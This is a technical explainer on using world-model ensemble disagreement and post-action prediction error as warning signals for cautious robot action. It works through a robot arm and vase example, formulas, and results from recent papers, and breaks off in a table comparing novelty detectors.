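# World-model uncertainty and prediction error as signals for cautious action

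## World models, unfamiliar situations and the case for caution

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next from its past observations and the action it takes. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to predict the results of actions before carrying them out. Before the agent acts, several separately trained models can predict the result of the same action, and the spread of their predictions indicates how much the training data left uncertain. After the agent acts, comparing the prediction with the new observation gives the prediction error. Researchers have proposed that when either measure gets too high, the agent should plan more conservatively, stop, retreat or ask a person for help.

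### How a world model chooses an action

A robot arm might have to move a wooden block from the left side of a table to the right, with a glass vase standing in the middle. The system views the table through one camera, and its goal is to match a photograph that shows the block on the right and the vase still upright.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) had robot arms in two laboratories pick up and place objects, specifying the task only with photographs. Their world model had learned the effects of robot movements from under 62 hours of video, none of it from either laboratory.

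The encoder first turns each camera image into a latent state, the set of numbers the model uses to represent the situation. In V-JEPA 2, a frame of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 1,408 numbers for each patch. That is more numbers than the image had, so the encoder condenses the image by leaving out information, not by reducing the amount of data. The training method favours the predictable parts of a scene, such as the path of a moving object, over details like the position of each leaf on a tree.

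Next comes the action-conditioned predictor. An action here is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens or closes. Leaving out the history and the arm's own pose, which the real predictor also receives, the forecast is

ẑₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ, aₜ)

where zₜ is the current latent state, aₜ the action, and the hat marks a forecast. To train P, Assran and colleagues kept the encoder fixed, ran through recorded clips of a robot arm, and adjusted the predictor to shrink the sum of absolute differences between each forecast and the encoder's output for the frame that really came next.

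A rollout chains these forecasts by feeding ẑₜ₊₁ back into the model with a second action to get ẑₜ₊₂, and so on, without any new image. Errors from each step carry over to the next. Assran and colleagues added a two-step rollout to the training loss to limit this, but they still list declining accuracy over long rollouts as a limitation.

Planning is then a search over imagined action sequences. If g is the latent state of the goal photograph and h the number of steps the plan looks ahead, the planner wants the sequence with the smallest distance

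‖ẑₜ₊ₕ − g‖₁

The planner draws several hundred random action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each one leads, keeps those that end nearest the goal, draws new sequences around them, and repeats. The arm carries out only the first action of the best plan, then the camera takes another image and the search starts again. In the V-JEPA 2 experiments, each decision used 800 samples and ten rounds of refinement, and took 16 seconds. The arms placed a cup correctly in 80% of trials and a box in 65%, but grasped a box in only 25%. These figures are rough because each laboratory ran only ten trials per task.

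Suppose the vase is back on the table, and the training videos showed plenty of blocks and cups but hardly any tall glass. The predictor might forecast that the gripper passes through the middle of the table while the vase stays standing. That plan would score very well, because its predicted end state matches the photograph and its path is the shortest. A planner that picks the best-scoring of several hundred forecasts will tend to pick ones whose errors raise their scores.

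Once the arm has moved, the camera delivers a new image and the encoder produces a latent state from that as well. There are now two latent states for the same moment, one predicted in advance and one inferred after seeing the image. The recurrent state-space model, the architecture behind earlier versions of the Dreamer agent, writes them as two separate probability distributions, which Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, set out as follows:

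predicted: p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

inferred: q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The inference uses the same inputs as the prediction, plus the observation oₜ. Training pulls the two distributions together, so the prediction can replace the inference when no image is available, as in a rollout. In V-JEPA 2 the inferred state depends only on the new frame, whereas in the recurrent model it also depends on the previous latent state, so memory affects how the model interprets the image.

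The predicted and inferred states provide two warning signals. Ensemble disagreement compares several predicted states with one another, so the planner can compute it before the arm moves. Prediction error compares a predicted state with the inferred one, so it is available only after the arm has moved. If the vase is already tipping by then, the measurement is accurate but comes too late to prevent it.

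### Two families of world model

World models differ in their training objectives. The Dreamer family learns by reconstructing images. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, in which an encoder compresses each video frame into a small latent code and a decoder redraws the frame from that code. During training, the researchers hide up to 90% of the image patches from the encoder, which forces it to learn how the parts of a scene relate to each other. A second network learns to predict the next code from past codes and actions. Unlike the block-moving arm, Dreamer 4 does not search when choosing an action. Instead, it trains a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, on rollouts inside the model. The resulting agent learned only from recorded play and obtained diamonds in Minecraft, a task of more than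 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

The other family, joint-embedding predictive architectures or JEPAs, predicts only in latent space and includes V-JEPA 2. *H-JEPA* (2026) distinguishes these models by their lack of a decoder and a reward model. They don't have to reproduce fine visual detail, such as blades of grass. But if the encoder and predictor learn together, the encoder can make every prediction perfect by outputting the same numbers whatever it sees. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) describes this "representation collapse" and the usual remedies, such as computing the training targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

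Collapse also makes prediction error a poor signal for caution, because a collapsed encoder would always give an error of zero, even while the vase shattered. Low error in a latent space is reassuring only to the extent that the latent state represents whatever one is worried about. Reconstruction gives some protection, since a decoder cannot reproduce a vase that is missing from the latent state, and a person can look at the decoded forecast. How much protection either family of models gives in practice is an empirical question.

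V-JEPA 2.1, a joint-embedding model that appeared in March 2026, has an encoder that keeps more spatial detail than its predecessor's. Mur-Labadia and colleagues found that grasping a cup succeeded in 80% of ten tasks, against 60% with V-JEPA 2, once the planner looked eight steps ahead. In *RoboJEPA* (October 2026), Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues put predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on top of the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and trained them on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot. Models below 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. The predictor is deterministic and returns a single forecast with no indication of its uncertainty, so any measure of uncertainty has to come from elsewhere.

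Dreamer 4, from September 2025, appears to be the latest Dreamer model, and it replaced the recurrent state-space model with a transformer. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, still used it as the template for their own 350-million-parameter model in June 2026. Much of the published work on uncertainty in Dreamer-type models concerns the older recurrent design, so its results may not carry over to the new one.

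### Distribution shift and silent failure

All of these models learn from a finite set of recordings. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in those recordings and the situations in which the model is used. A situation unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution. For the arm, the shift could come from a new vase, a lamp moved to the other side of the table, or a bumped camera.

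Robot policies can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tested one on long household tasks, where it succeeded 73.8% of the time under unaltered conditions. Under the most damaging of four kinds of change, success fell to 55.0%, then 22.5%, then zero as the change grew through three levels. Moving the robot's starting position lowered success by at most 26.3 percentage points. Lighting changes barely affected average success, although individual tasks got better or worse.

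In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), moving the target object hurt 11 of 14 policies more than any other change did. One of the others, X-VLA, dropped from 68.2% to 36.0% when the camera shifted by a quarter of the benchmark's full amount. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), two policies that did well in the original layout failed every attempt on all five tasks when the researchers swapped the positions of objects. The kind of change seems to matter at least as much as its size.

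These success rates do not by themselves show that the failures were silent. That follows from how such a policy works, since it returns a motor command for any image and nothing in the command marks the image as unfamiliar. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds that the black-box character of modern policies hides from operators whether the robot is still within its training distribution, and whether it is in a part of that distribution where experience was dense enough to rely on.

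World models are also vulnerable to distribution shift. Assran and colleagues had to try several camera positions manually before finding one that worked, because the model must infer from the image which way "left" is for the arm, and the robot's base was often out of view. Hansen and Wang describe an encoder that, given an unseen maze, reconstructed the agent and the goal in the right places but drew the walls of a maze from its training data, so every later prediction was for the wrong maze.

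A world model's last forecast can be checked against the next camera image, which arrives anyway. A policy without a world model has no equivalent check, because nothing shows afterwards what the right action would have been. This is the main practical reason to look for warning signals in world models.

### The argument for caution, and its history

The idea that a learning system should act cautiously in unfamiliar situations is about a decade old in AI safety research. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed robustness to distributional change among five research problems, using a fictional office-cleaning robot as their example. They wanted a model in unfamiliar conditions to often perform well, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can respond by "taking conservative actions or soliciting human input".

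The paper also describes a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box, but this example illustrates a different problem. The robot's reward depends only on the box, so it could predict the breakage perfectly and still go ahead. Caution triggered by uncertainty helps when an agent doesn't know what its actions will do, but not when its objective leaves out the vase.

For the case of ignorance, the argument has five premises:

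1. The signal rises where the model's predictions are unreliable.
2. Unreliable predictions go with danger.
3. Engineers can set the alarm threshold in advance.
4. Some available response is safer than carrying on.
5. The cost of that response is worth bearing.

The conclusion depends on all five, and each can fail independently, so the following sections test each one against evidence. Some early findings and doubts already show where the difficulties are.

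Signals from inside a world model can indicate when its predictions are unreliable. Hansen and Wang computed three such signals from their model, without labels or extra training, on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, and all three rose with the rollout's actual error. However, those sequences came from tasks the model had trained on. Berger and colleagues found that in the older recurrent design, rollouts that began in unfamiliar states drifted back towards familiar regions of the latent space. Ensemble disagreement fell there, even as the forecast moved further from what really happened. In the vase example, the arm's predictors could all agree that the vase is safe when it is not.

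A world model's prediction error and uncertainty are imperfect signs of danger. Zholus and colleagues report a strong correlation between a model's rollout error on held-out data and its success at planning, so these errors probably matter. But they compared whole models, and a cautious agent has to judge which moments are dangerous. An unfamiliar patterned tablecloth could make every forecast wrong without putting anything at risk, while a familiar vase close to the gripper could still break. An alarm based on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, would go off for the tablecloth and could miss the vase.

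Engineers usually have only familiar scenes on which to set the alarm's threshold, but the alarm is meant for unfamiliar ones. Amodei and colleagues wanted statistical assurances about how often undetected failures would occur. Any such assurance depends on an assumption about how the unfamiliar scenes relate to the familiar ones.

They also warned that ceasing to act "may be anything but passive" if the robot is carrying a heavy box. An arm that freezes with the block resting against the vase poses much the same problem. A safety filter replaces a refused action with a backup such as braking, so it works only if the backup is safe from wherever the arm happens to be. In their example of a good backup, a robot helicopter overrides its policy and climbs whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works because the designers knew about the hazard beforehand.

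Caution also takes time and attention. Running five full predictors instead of one, to see whether they disagree, takes roughly five times the computing, and the robot arm already needs 16 seconds to choose a movement. People are even slower, and Amodei and colleagues expected that a learning agent might have to refer too many actions to a human overseer to be practical, or might need answers faster than a person could give them.

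## Ensemble disagreement as a measure of what a model has not learned

A forecast can be uncertain because the world is random or because the model has had too little data. Suppose the robot arm can press either of two buttons. One tosses a fair coin, and the training recordings include thousands of its tosses. The other starts a machine that always shows the same face, but the machine appears in no recording, and nothing in the recordings indicates which face it shows. Before the arm presses anything, a sensible forecast for either button is a 50% chance of heads. Another thousand tosses would leave the coin's forecast at 50%, but a few presses of the other button would bring the machine's forecast close to certainty.

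The coin's uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness in the world and more data would not reduce it. The machine's uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data. Only epistemic uncertainty should count as unfamiliarity. An agent that stopped at every uncertain outcome would stop at every coin toss, and a person it asked for help could not predict the toss either. Aleatoric uncertainty still matters for planning. If tails would knock over the vase, a 50% chance of tails is a good reason not to press the button. But the model has already learned this risk, so the planner can weigh it like any other predicted outcome.

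A single forecast of 50% doesn't distinguish the two buttons, but forecasts from several models can. For the coin, all the models would forecast about 50%. For the machine, half might forecast 95% and the other half 5%, which still averages to 50%.

### Training an ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training several neural networks and using their combined output to estimate uncertainty. For a world model, the procedure goes as follows:

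1. Give several networks the same design but different random starting weights.
2. Train each network on the same recordings in a different random order. Some researchers also give each network its own random resample of the recordings.
3. Have each network output a mean μ and a variance σ² for every number it predicts, instead of a single value.
4. Give all the trained networks the same state and action, and compare their outputs.

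Where the recordings are dense, training pushes every network towards the same predictions, so the starting weights hardly matter. Far from the recordings, no targets correct the networks, so their predictions depend on how each one extends what it has learned, which varies with its starting weights and the order of its data. Five networks trained on the tabletop videos would make similar predictions about how a wooden block slides. For the tall glass vase, one might predict that it tips, another that it slides, and another that it stays put.

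Networks with the same design and training data can also make the same mistakes, in which case they will agree on a wrong forecast. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) describes training 30 small networks with separate starting weights and batches of data, then keeping the 20 with the lowest validation errors. Even so, it notes that some correlation between the networks may be inevitable.

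The variance that each network predicts depends on the training loss. The usual choice is the Gaussian log-likelihood, under which the network minimises

(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ln σ

where y is the value that really came next. A σ that is too small makes every miss expensive, and a σ that is too large adds to the second term, so the best σ matches the typical size of the miss. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the released code of a world model for a four-legged robot and found a different loss. The code drew a random sample from each forecast and penalised its squared distance from y. On average that penalty is (y − μ)² + σ², which is smallest when σ is zero. The predicted variances therefore collapsed, although the model's developers had described them as capturing aleatoric uncertainty.

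The networks take only the current latent state and a proposed action as input, so a planner can compute their disagreement for every action it is considering.

### Measuring disagreement

Suppose an ensemble has K members, and member k predicts a bell curve with mean μₖ and variance σₖ². Write μ̄ for the average of the means. The variance of the combined forecast then splits into two parts:

total variance = (1/K) Σ σₖ² + (1/K) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²

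The left-hand sum is the average of the members' own variances, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The right-hand sum is the variance of the members' means, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) describes a planner that adds the two, so its forecasts widen wherever the members diverge. An alarm for unfamiliar situations should use only the variance of the means.

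The other common measure uses entropy, which is larger the more spread out a distribution is. If pₖ is member k's forecast and H is entropy, disagreement is the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the average entropy of the members:

D = H( (1/K) Σ pₖ ) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

For the coin, the averaged forecast and each member's forecast all have an entropy of 1 bit, so D is 0. For the machine, the averaged forecast also has 1 bit, but each member's forecast of 95% or 5% has only 0.29 bits, so D is 0.71. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula as an expected information gain, which is how much the outcome should reveal about which member is right. One press of the machine reveals a lot about that, while a toss of the coin reveals nothing.

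With bell curves there is a complication, because the ordinary entropy of an average of several bell curves has no exact formula. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) gets around this by using the quadratic Rényi entropy instead:

H₂(p) = −ln ∫ p(x)² dx

With H₂ in place of H, D becomes the Jensen-Rényi divergence. The integral splits into one simple term for each pair of members, a step that Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, write out for another use. For two members with the same σ, whose means are a distance d apart, it reduces to

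D = −ln[ (1 + exp(−d² / 4σ²)) / 2 ]

Suppose the arm pushes an object and two members predict how many centimetres the object will travel. The recordings include many pushes of a marble over a bumpy tray, where the distance varies from push to push, and hardly any pushes of a vase.

| | Marble | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 (mean ± σ) | 10.0 ± 3 | 9.0 ± 0.3 |
| Member 2 (mean ± σ) | 10.2 ± 3 | 11.0 ± 0.3 |
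| Average of the variances | 9.00 | 0.09 |
| Variance of the means | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Total variance | 9.01 | 1.09 |
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 0.0006 | 0.69 |

An alarm based on total variance would go off for the marble but not for the vase, even though both measures of disagreement are higher for the vase.

The Jensen-Rényi divergence cannot exceed ln K, which is 0.69 for two members and 1.61 for five. If the vase forecasts were 20 centimetres apart instead of 2, the divergence would still be 0.69, while the variance of the means would rise from 1 to 100. The divergence is also very sensitive to the members' own variances. Two members that predict 10.00 and 10.05 centimetres, only half a millimetre apart, also score 0.69 if each has a σ of 0.01. *Model-Based Active Exploration* raises a similar concern about nearly deterministic environments, where an agent could waste effort on tiny differences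 between very confident models. Collapsed variances, like those that Singh found, would make this much worse. The variance of the means doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the scale of each latent number, so a threshold chosen for one model is of little use for another.

### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

Training ten copies of a small network is easy, but Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) write in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* that standard ensembles require too much computing to be practical for large video models, which typically have billions of parameters. Running several full predictors also multiplies the computing needed for each decision.

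One option that takes less compute is to keep a single large model and train several small predictors on its latent states. Berger and colleagues used five, each with five layers of 300 units, and kept their training from changing the world model. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained five or ten on a frozen model and measured their disagreement with the Jensen-Rényi divergence. The drawback is that the small predictors all start from the same latent state. The five members of the robot model that Singh tested share even more, a recurrent trunk, and can disagree only about the information it carries.

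A single generative world model can also produce several forecasts, because it makes each one by refining random noise and can start from different noise each time. Measuring the spread of these forecasts requires no extra training, but the spread measures something different from ensemble disagreement. A model that had learned a fair coin perfectly should predict heads from half the noise seeds and tails from the rest, so the spread would be large even though the model had nothing left to learn. This problem is more serious in more random environments.

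Ensemble disagreement may also be a weaker signal when the models are large. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes a collapse of epistemic uncertainty in large models. It proposes that a large network already behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones, so separately trained copies would disagree less.

### Three warning signals from one model

Hansen and Wang made the fullest attempt to get warning signals from a single large generative model. They collected 427 hours of video, in 65,600 recordings, from 210 simulated tasks including robot arm control, walking and arcade games. They trained on 200 tasks and held back 10. Their 350-million-parameter model has an encoder and a decoder of 50 million parameters each, and a 250-million-parameter predictor that refines noise into the next latent state over eight steps.

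They looked for three kinds of failure, which they called hallucinations because the video still looks plausible. The encoder and decoder can misrepresent the scene before any prediction starts, as with the unseen maze. The predictor can ignore the action and produce much the same future whatever the agent does. A long rollout can drift into impossible events, such as a ball reappearing in play after a point in Pong. They proposed one signal for each kind, but the three signals tracked much the same errors.

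The tokenizer round-trip residual decodes the predicted latent state ẑ into an image, encodes that image again, and measures how far the result has moved:

uᵣ = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

A predicted state unlike anything in the training data tends to change when it is decoded and encoded again, and the residual measures that change. Flow instability measures how much the model's estimate of the final result shifts between the later refinement steps. If the state and action determine the result, the estimate settles quickly. Inter-seed variance is the spread of forecasts from different noise seeds. Flow instability adds almost no computation, because the model takes the refinement steps anyway. The residual needs one extra decoding and encoding, and the variance needs a full forecast for every seed.

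All three signals also rise when a lot is moving, so Hansen and Wang divided each by m, the typical change in the latent state from one frame to the next. On the roughly 9,000 held-out sequences, all three normalized signals had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, meaning that higher signals went with worse rollouts. They did not give a separate correlation for each signal, but they tested how well each one identified two of the failures. The scores below are AUROC values, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure, so 0.5 is chance.

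| Signal | Ignores the action | Rollout diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, normalized | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, normalized | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance, normalized | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, not normalized | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Scene motion m alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours in the data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames per task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

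The results for action-ignoring are good, but those for divergence are less impressive than they look, because scene motion alone scores 0.927, which beats the residual and nearly matches the other two signals. A likely reason is that Hansen and Wang measured rollout quality as the improvement over repeating the last frame. When little moves, repeating the last frame is hard to beat, so the model's rollout will often count as a failure. Dividing the signals by m also raises them in those scenes, so some of the 0.80 correlation may come from the division rather than from the uncertainty signals.

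The held-out tasks provide cleaner evidence that the normalized residual rises with unfamiliarity. It averaged 1.3 on ten familiar tasks and 3.9 on ten unseen ones, where image reconstruction was also far worse. Hansen and Wang then retrained the model on 50 random-policy recordings per task. Updating only the predictor left the residual on the unseen tasks at about 4.2, but updating the encoder and decoder too reduced it to 1.2.

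Hansen and Wang conclude from results like these that hallucination is primarily a problem of data coverage. In the original training set, the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. Extra training that sampled tasks equally improved rollouts by 0.88 decibels and lowered all three signals. They also used the residual as a curiosity reward to choose which new data to collect. These experiments show that more and better-balanced data helps, but not that architecture matters less, since they tested only one design at one size, in simulation.

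### Training a model to estimate its own accuracy

Mei and colleagues trained a video model to predict the accuracy of its own output through a probe, a small network attached to the model's internal features. For each small piece of the predicted latent video, the probe estimates the probability that the piece is within a chosen distance of the truth. They trained it with scoring rules whose expected score is best when the predicted probability matches the real frequency. If the probe is calibrated, about 80% of the pieces it gives 80% confidence should be accurate.

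The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points on DROID, a large dataset of robot-arm recordings. Mei and colleagues also made 50 recordings with a real robot arm after changing the background, lighting, clutter, target object or gripper, and calibration was only slightly worse. In one example, the model's prediction showed a green object in the gripper that wasn't there, and the probe marked that area as uncertain. The theoretical guarantee of calibration covers only situations like the training data, so the good result on unfamiliar scenes is encouraging but rests on this small test.

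Even a calibrated probe can be poor at picking out bad predictions. The correlation between the probe's confidence and the size of the error was only −0.15 on DROID, and between −0.17 and −0.37 for two versions on another robot dataset. Mei and colleagues also compared the probe with the spread of several videos generated by the same model. The spread had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, against −0.36 for the probe. The probe is therefore nearly as informative and takes much less compute, because it needs only one generated video, but neither is a strong guide to the error. The probe also cannot distinguish randomness from ignorance, because either can leave a 50% chance of being right.

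### Where disagreement tracks error

The best results for real ensembles come from models that predict a robot's joint positions and velocities, not images. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu et al., 2021) compared several uncertainty measures on simulated robots and found that ensemble variance matched the true prediction error most closely. It also found that uncertainty tracked prediction error better than it tracked distance from the training data, and that measures that performed well could be very confident far from that data. This is partly good for an alarm, since a forecast can be right in an unfamiliar place, but it means that low disagreement doesn't show that a situation is familiar.

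On the four-legged robot, Singh found a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and error over forecasts of 100 steps. Disagreement also predicted error better than a simple rule that later forecasts are worse. However, the disagreement was much too small. If it were a correct standard deviation, the truth would fall within that distance of the forecast 68% of the time, but over 100 steps it did so only 4.6% of the time. One cause was that the released code averages the members' forecasts after every step and feeds the average back to all of them, which keeps pulling them together. Letting each member continue from its own forecast raised the figure to 33%. All the data came from 200 seconds of one robot walking, and Singh could not establish which recordings the released model had trained on, so some of the test data may have been in its training set.

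This ensemble could be used to rank two forecasts by reliability, but not to estimate how wrong either was. The ranking is enough for a planner that compares candidate actions, but an alarm that should go off when the error reaches a certain size also requires an estimate of the error's size.

The evidence is weaker for models that predict latent states from images. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement was informative over single steps but fell over long rollouts as the forecasts drifted back to familiar states. They used the states with the highest disagreement as their unfamiliar starting points, so the experiment could confirm that high disagreement goes with large errors, but it couldn't reveal unfamiliar states where the ensemble wrongly agreed.

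*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found that ensemble disagreement ranked errors near the training data but became less reliable further away. Adjusting the score for closeness to the training data made the ranking worse in both held-out tests, where the unadjusted disagreement remained informative. This loss of reliability away from the training data matters for planning because a planner like V-JEPA 2's begins each search with random action sequences, some of which may be unlike anything in the recordings. Warnings matter most for these sequences, but disagreement is a weaker guide to their errors.

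## Prediction error and surprise after the agent has acted

Once the arm has moved, the agent can compare its forecast with the new camera image. The three common ways to measure the mismatch can give very different results for the same event.

### Three measures of a missed forecast

Latent prediction error is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred after seeing the new image:

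eₜ = ‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖

Log-probability surprise needs a model that assigns probabilities to observations. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the agent then observed:

sₜ = −ln p(oₜ | past observations and actions)

An observation with a forecast probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6.

Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changed the model's belief, meaning its probability distribution over latent states. If p is the predicted distribution and q the inferred one, as in the recurrent state-space model, it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

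Bₜ = KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(z) ln[ q(z) / p(z) ] dz

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and grows as q puts probability where p put very little.

Suppose the latent state is a single number, the position of the wooden block in centimetres. The forecast after a push is a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. The camera then measures the block's position as 15, with an error of standard deviation 1. The variances are 4 and 1, so the belief moves 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the way towards the reading. Its new mean is 14 and its new variance is 0.8.

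The latent prediction error is 14 − 10 = 4. The forecast for the reading itself has mean 10 and variance 4 + 1 = 5, so the log-probability surprise is ½ ln(2π × 5) + 5²/(2 × 5) = 4.22. For two bell curves the KL divergence is

B = ln(σₚ/σ_q) + [σ_q² + (μ_q − μₚ)²] / 2σₚ² − ½

which comes to 2.40 here. The table adds three other cases.

| Case | Forecast | Camera error | Reading | Latent error | Log-probability surprise | Bayesian surprise |
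|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast correct | 10 ± 2 | ± 1 | 10 | 0 | 1.72 | 0.40 |
| Block moved too far | 10 ± 2 | ± 1 | 15 | 4.00 | 4.22 | 2.40 |
| Very noisy camera | 10 ± 2 | ± 10 | 25 | 0.58 | 4.32 | 0.04 |
| Overconfident forecast | 10 ± 0.2 | ± 1 | 15 | 0.19 | 12.96 | 0.46 |

Even a perfect forecast doesn't score zero on the last two measures, because the forecast included some spread and the reading narrows the belief. With the noisy camera, the log-probability surprise is about the same as when the block really moved too far, but the belief hardly changes because the camera's readings are weak evidence.

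The overconfident forecast is the worrying case because its Bayesian surprise is close to that of a correct forecast, even though its log-probability surprise is by far the highest in the table. The old belief determines how much weight the new reading gets, so an overconfident model gives too little weight to evidence against its forecast. This also shrinks the latent error, because the inferred state stays close to the forecast. V-JEPA 2 avoids this problem because its inferred state depends only on the new frame. However, its predictor returns a single forecast without probabilities, so only the latent error is available of the three measures.

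### What observation adds to disagreement

These measures don't need an ensemble, and they add little computation because the agent already has to encode the new image to choose its next action. They can also detect an error that every member of an ensemble shares, as long as the latent state represents whatever went wrong.

Prediction error is available only after the agent has acted, so it can help prevent only the harm that later actions can still avoid. If a robot gripper touches a vase gently and the vase moves more easily than forecast, the arm can stop before pushing further. But a car that detects ice only when it skids in a bend may have no good action left. The error also measures how wrong the last forecast was, so using it as a warning assumes that the next forecast will be wrong for the same reason.

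### Random noise on a television

If a television in the laboratory shows random static, no model can predict the next pattern, so the prediction error stays high however much the model trains. The static is harmless, and there is nothing to learn from it. This is the noisy-television problem from research on curiosity, where an agent rewarded for prediction errors may never leave the screen. An agent that instead stops whenever its prediction error is high would never be able to work in front of the television.

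Latent error and log-probability surprise both stay high for the static. Bayesian surprise stays low, as the noisy-camera example in the table suggests, only if the latent state leaves the static out. A Dreamer-type model has to reconstruct the image from its latent state, so static could produce new Bayesian surprise with every frame. With the fair coin, even a model that has learned the coin perfectly has a Bayesian surprise of ln 2 nats, or 1 bit, on every toss, because its belief goes from 50% heads before the toss to 100% heads or tails after it. Ensemble disagreement, by contrast, is zero for the coin.

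In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues added increasing noise to the sensors of an agent built on DreamerV3, a recurrent model. They tested it in a driving simulator and a set of simulated robot tasks. The agent's Bayesian surprise rose with the intensity of the noise, and they used this to identify which sensors had failed.

At each step, their agent looks for the subset of its sensors that gives the lowest Bayesian surprise and ignores the others. During training they switched sensors off at random so that a missing sensor would not itself cause surprise. They then corrupted up to five sensors with glare, jitter, blocked views, delays and other faults without informing the agent. Its driving score dropped less than the scores of an unmodified agent and an agent trained with random sensor dropout but unable to choose between sensors. Under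 Gaussian noise it scored as well as an agent trained on that noise.

In these tests, at least one sensor always stayed clean, and every fault corrupted the signal. If the vase really had fallen, the camera that showed it would cause the highest surprise, and an agent following the same rule would ignore that camera. The rule also favours uninformative sensors, because they leave the belief unchanged and score zero. The method lets designers mark some sensors as required, which would limit both problems.

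An agent with a single sensor cannot switch to another, so Zollicoffer and colleagues had it test each image instead. The model encodes and redraws the image without using its memory, and if the redrawing error is more than five standard deviations from the normal average, it tries to clean up the image. If the cleaned image also fails, the agent rejects it and relies on its own predictions until an acceptable image arrives. Because these predictions can drift from reality, the agent resets its memory when it next accepts an image. On a four-lane driving task, this method scored best under every type of noise they tried. They also applied it to Cosmos, a large video model, with 75% of the input corrupted, and a video quality score rose from 0.755 to 0.810. That score does not measure whether a robot relying on the generated video would act safely.

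### Small errors that add up

In a slow drift, every prediction error is small but the total is dangerous. Suppose the block slips 1 millimetre through the gripper at each step, while the normal error is about 2 millimetres. A one-step forecast starts again from the latest image each time, so it never misses by much, even though the block has slipped 5 centimetres after 50 steps.

A multi-step error compares the present with a forecast made several steps earlier. A forecast from ten steps ago would put the block 1 centimetre away from where it is now, which is easier to notice. But *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's errors also accumulate over a rollout, so the normal error for ten steps is larger too. An alarm therefore needs a separate normal level for each forecast length, and longer forecasts help only if the drift grows faster than the model's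 ordinary errors.

Another remedy is to keep a running total of the one-step errors. The usual method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

Here k is an allowance slightly above the normal error, so the total keeps falling back to zero in normal conditions. If k is 2.5 millimetres and the drift raises the average error to 3 millimetres, the total grows by 0.5 millimetres per step and reaches a limit of 10 millimetres after 20 steps. A lower limit would catch the drift sooner but would also cause more false alarms.

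In earlier work, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, tested how quickly such measures detect a lasting change in the world. They trained agents on the recurrent model DreamerV2 in simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robot control, then changed the rules or the appearance of each environment and recorded 300 episodes per change. Their own detector compares the Bayesian surprise with a limit that the model computes for itself:

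KL(q ‖ p(z | h)) ≤ KL(q ‖ p(z | h₀)) − KL(q ‖ p(z | h₀, x))

Here h is the model's memory, h₀ an empty memory, x the new image, and q the state inferred from both h and x. The right-hand side measures how much the image alone improves on a guess made with no information. In familiar conditions, the forecast from memory is accurate, so the left-hand side is small. An unfamiliar image tends to increase the left-hand side and decrease the right-hand side. The detector raises an alarm when the inequality fails, with no threshold to tune.

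They compared it with the average pixel difference between the predicted and inferred images, and with an older method that adds up the errors of a five-model ensemble with CUSUM. Each cell below gives the average delay in steps, then the AUROC.

| Change | KL limit | Pixel error | Ensemble with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | ≤ 0.01; ≥ 0.99 | 2.3; ≥ 0.99 | 2.9; 0.94 |
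| Boxing: only one arm works | 52.6; 0.71 | 22.5; 0.61 | 347.5; 0.51 |
| Seaquest: gravity added | 45.8; 0.95 | 24.1; 0.88 | 157.3; 0.39 |
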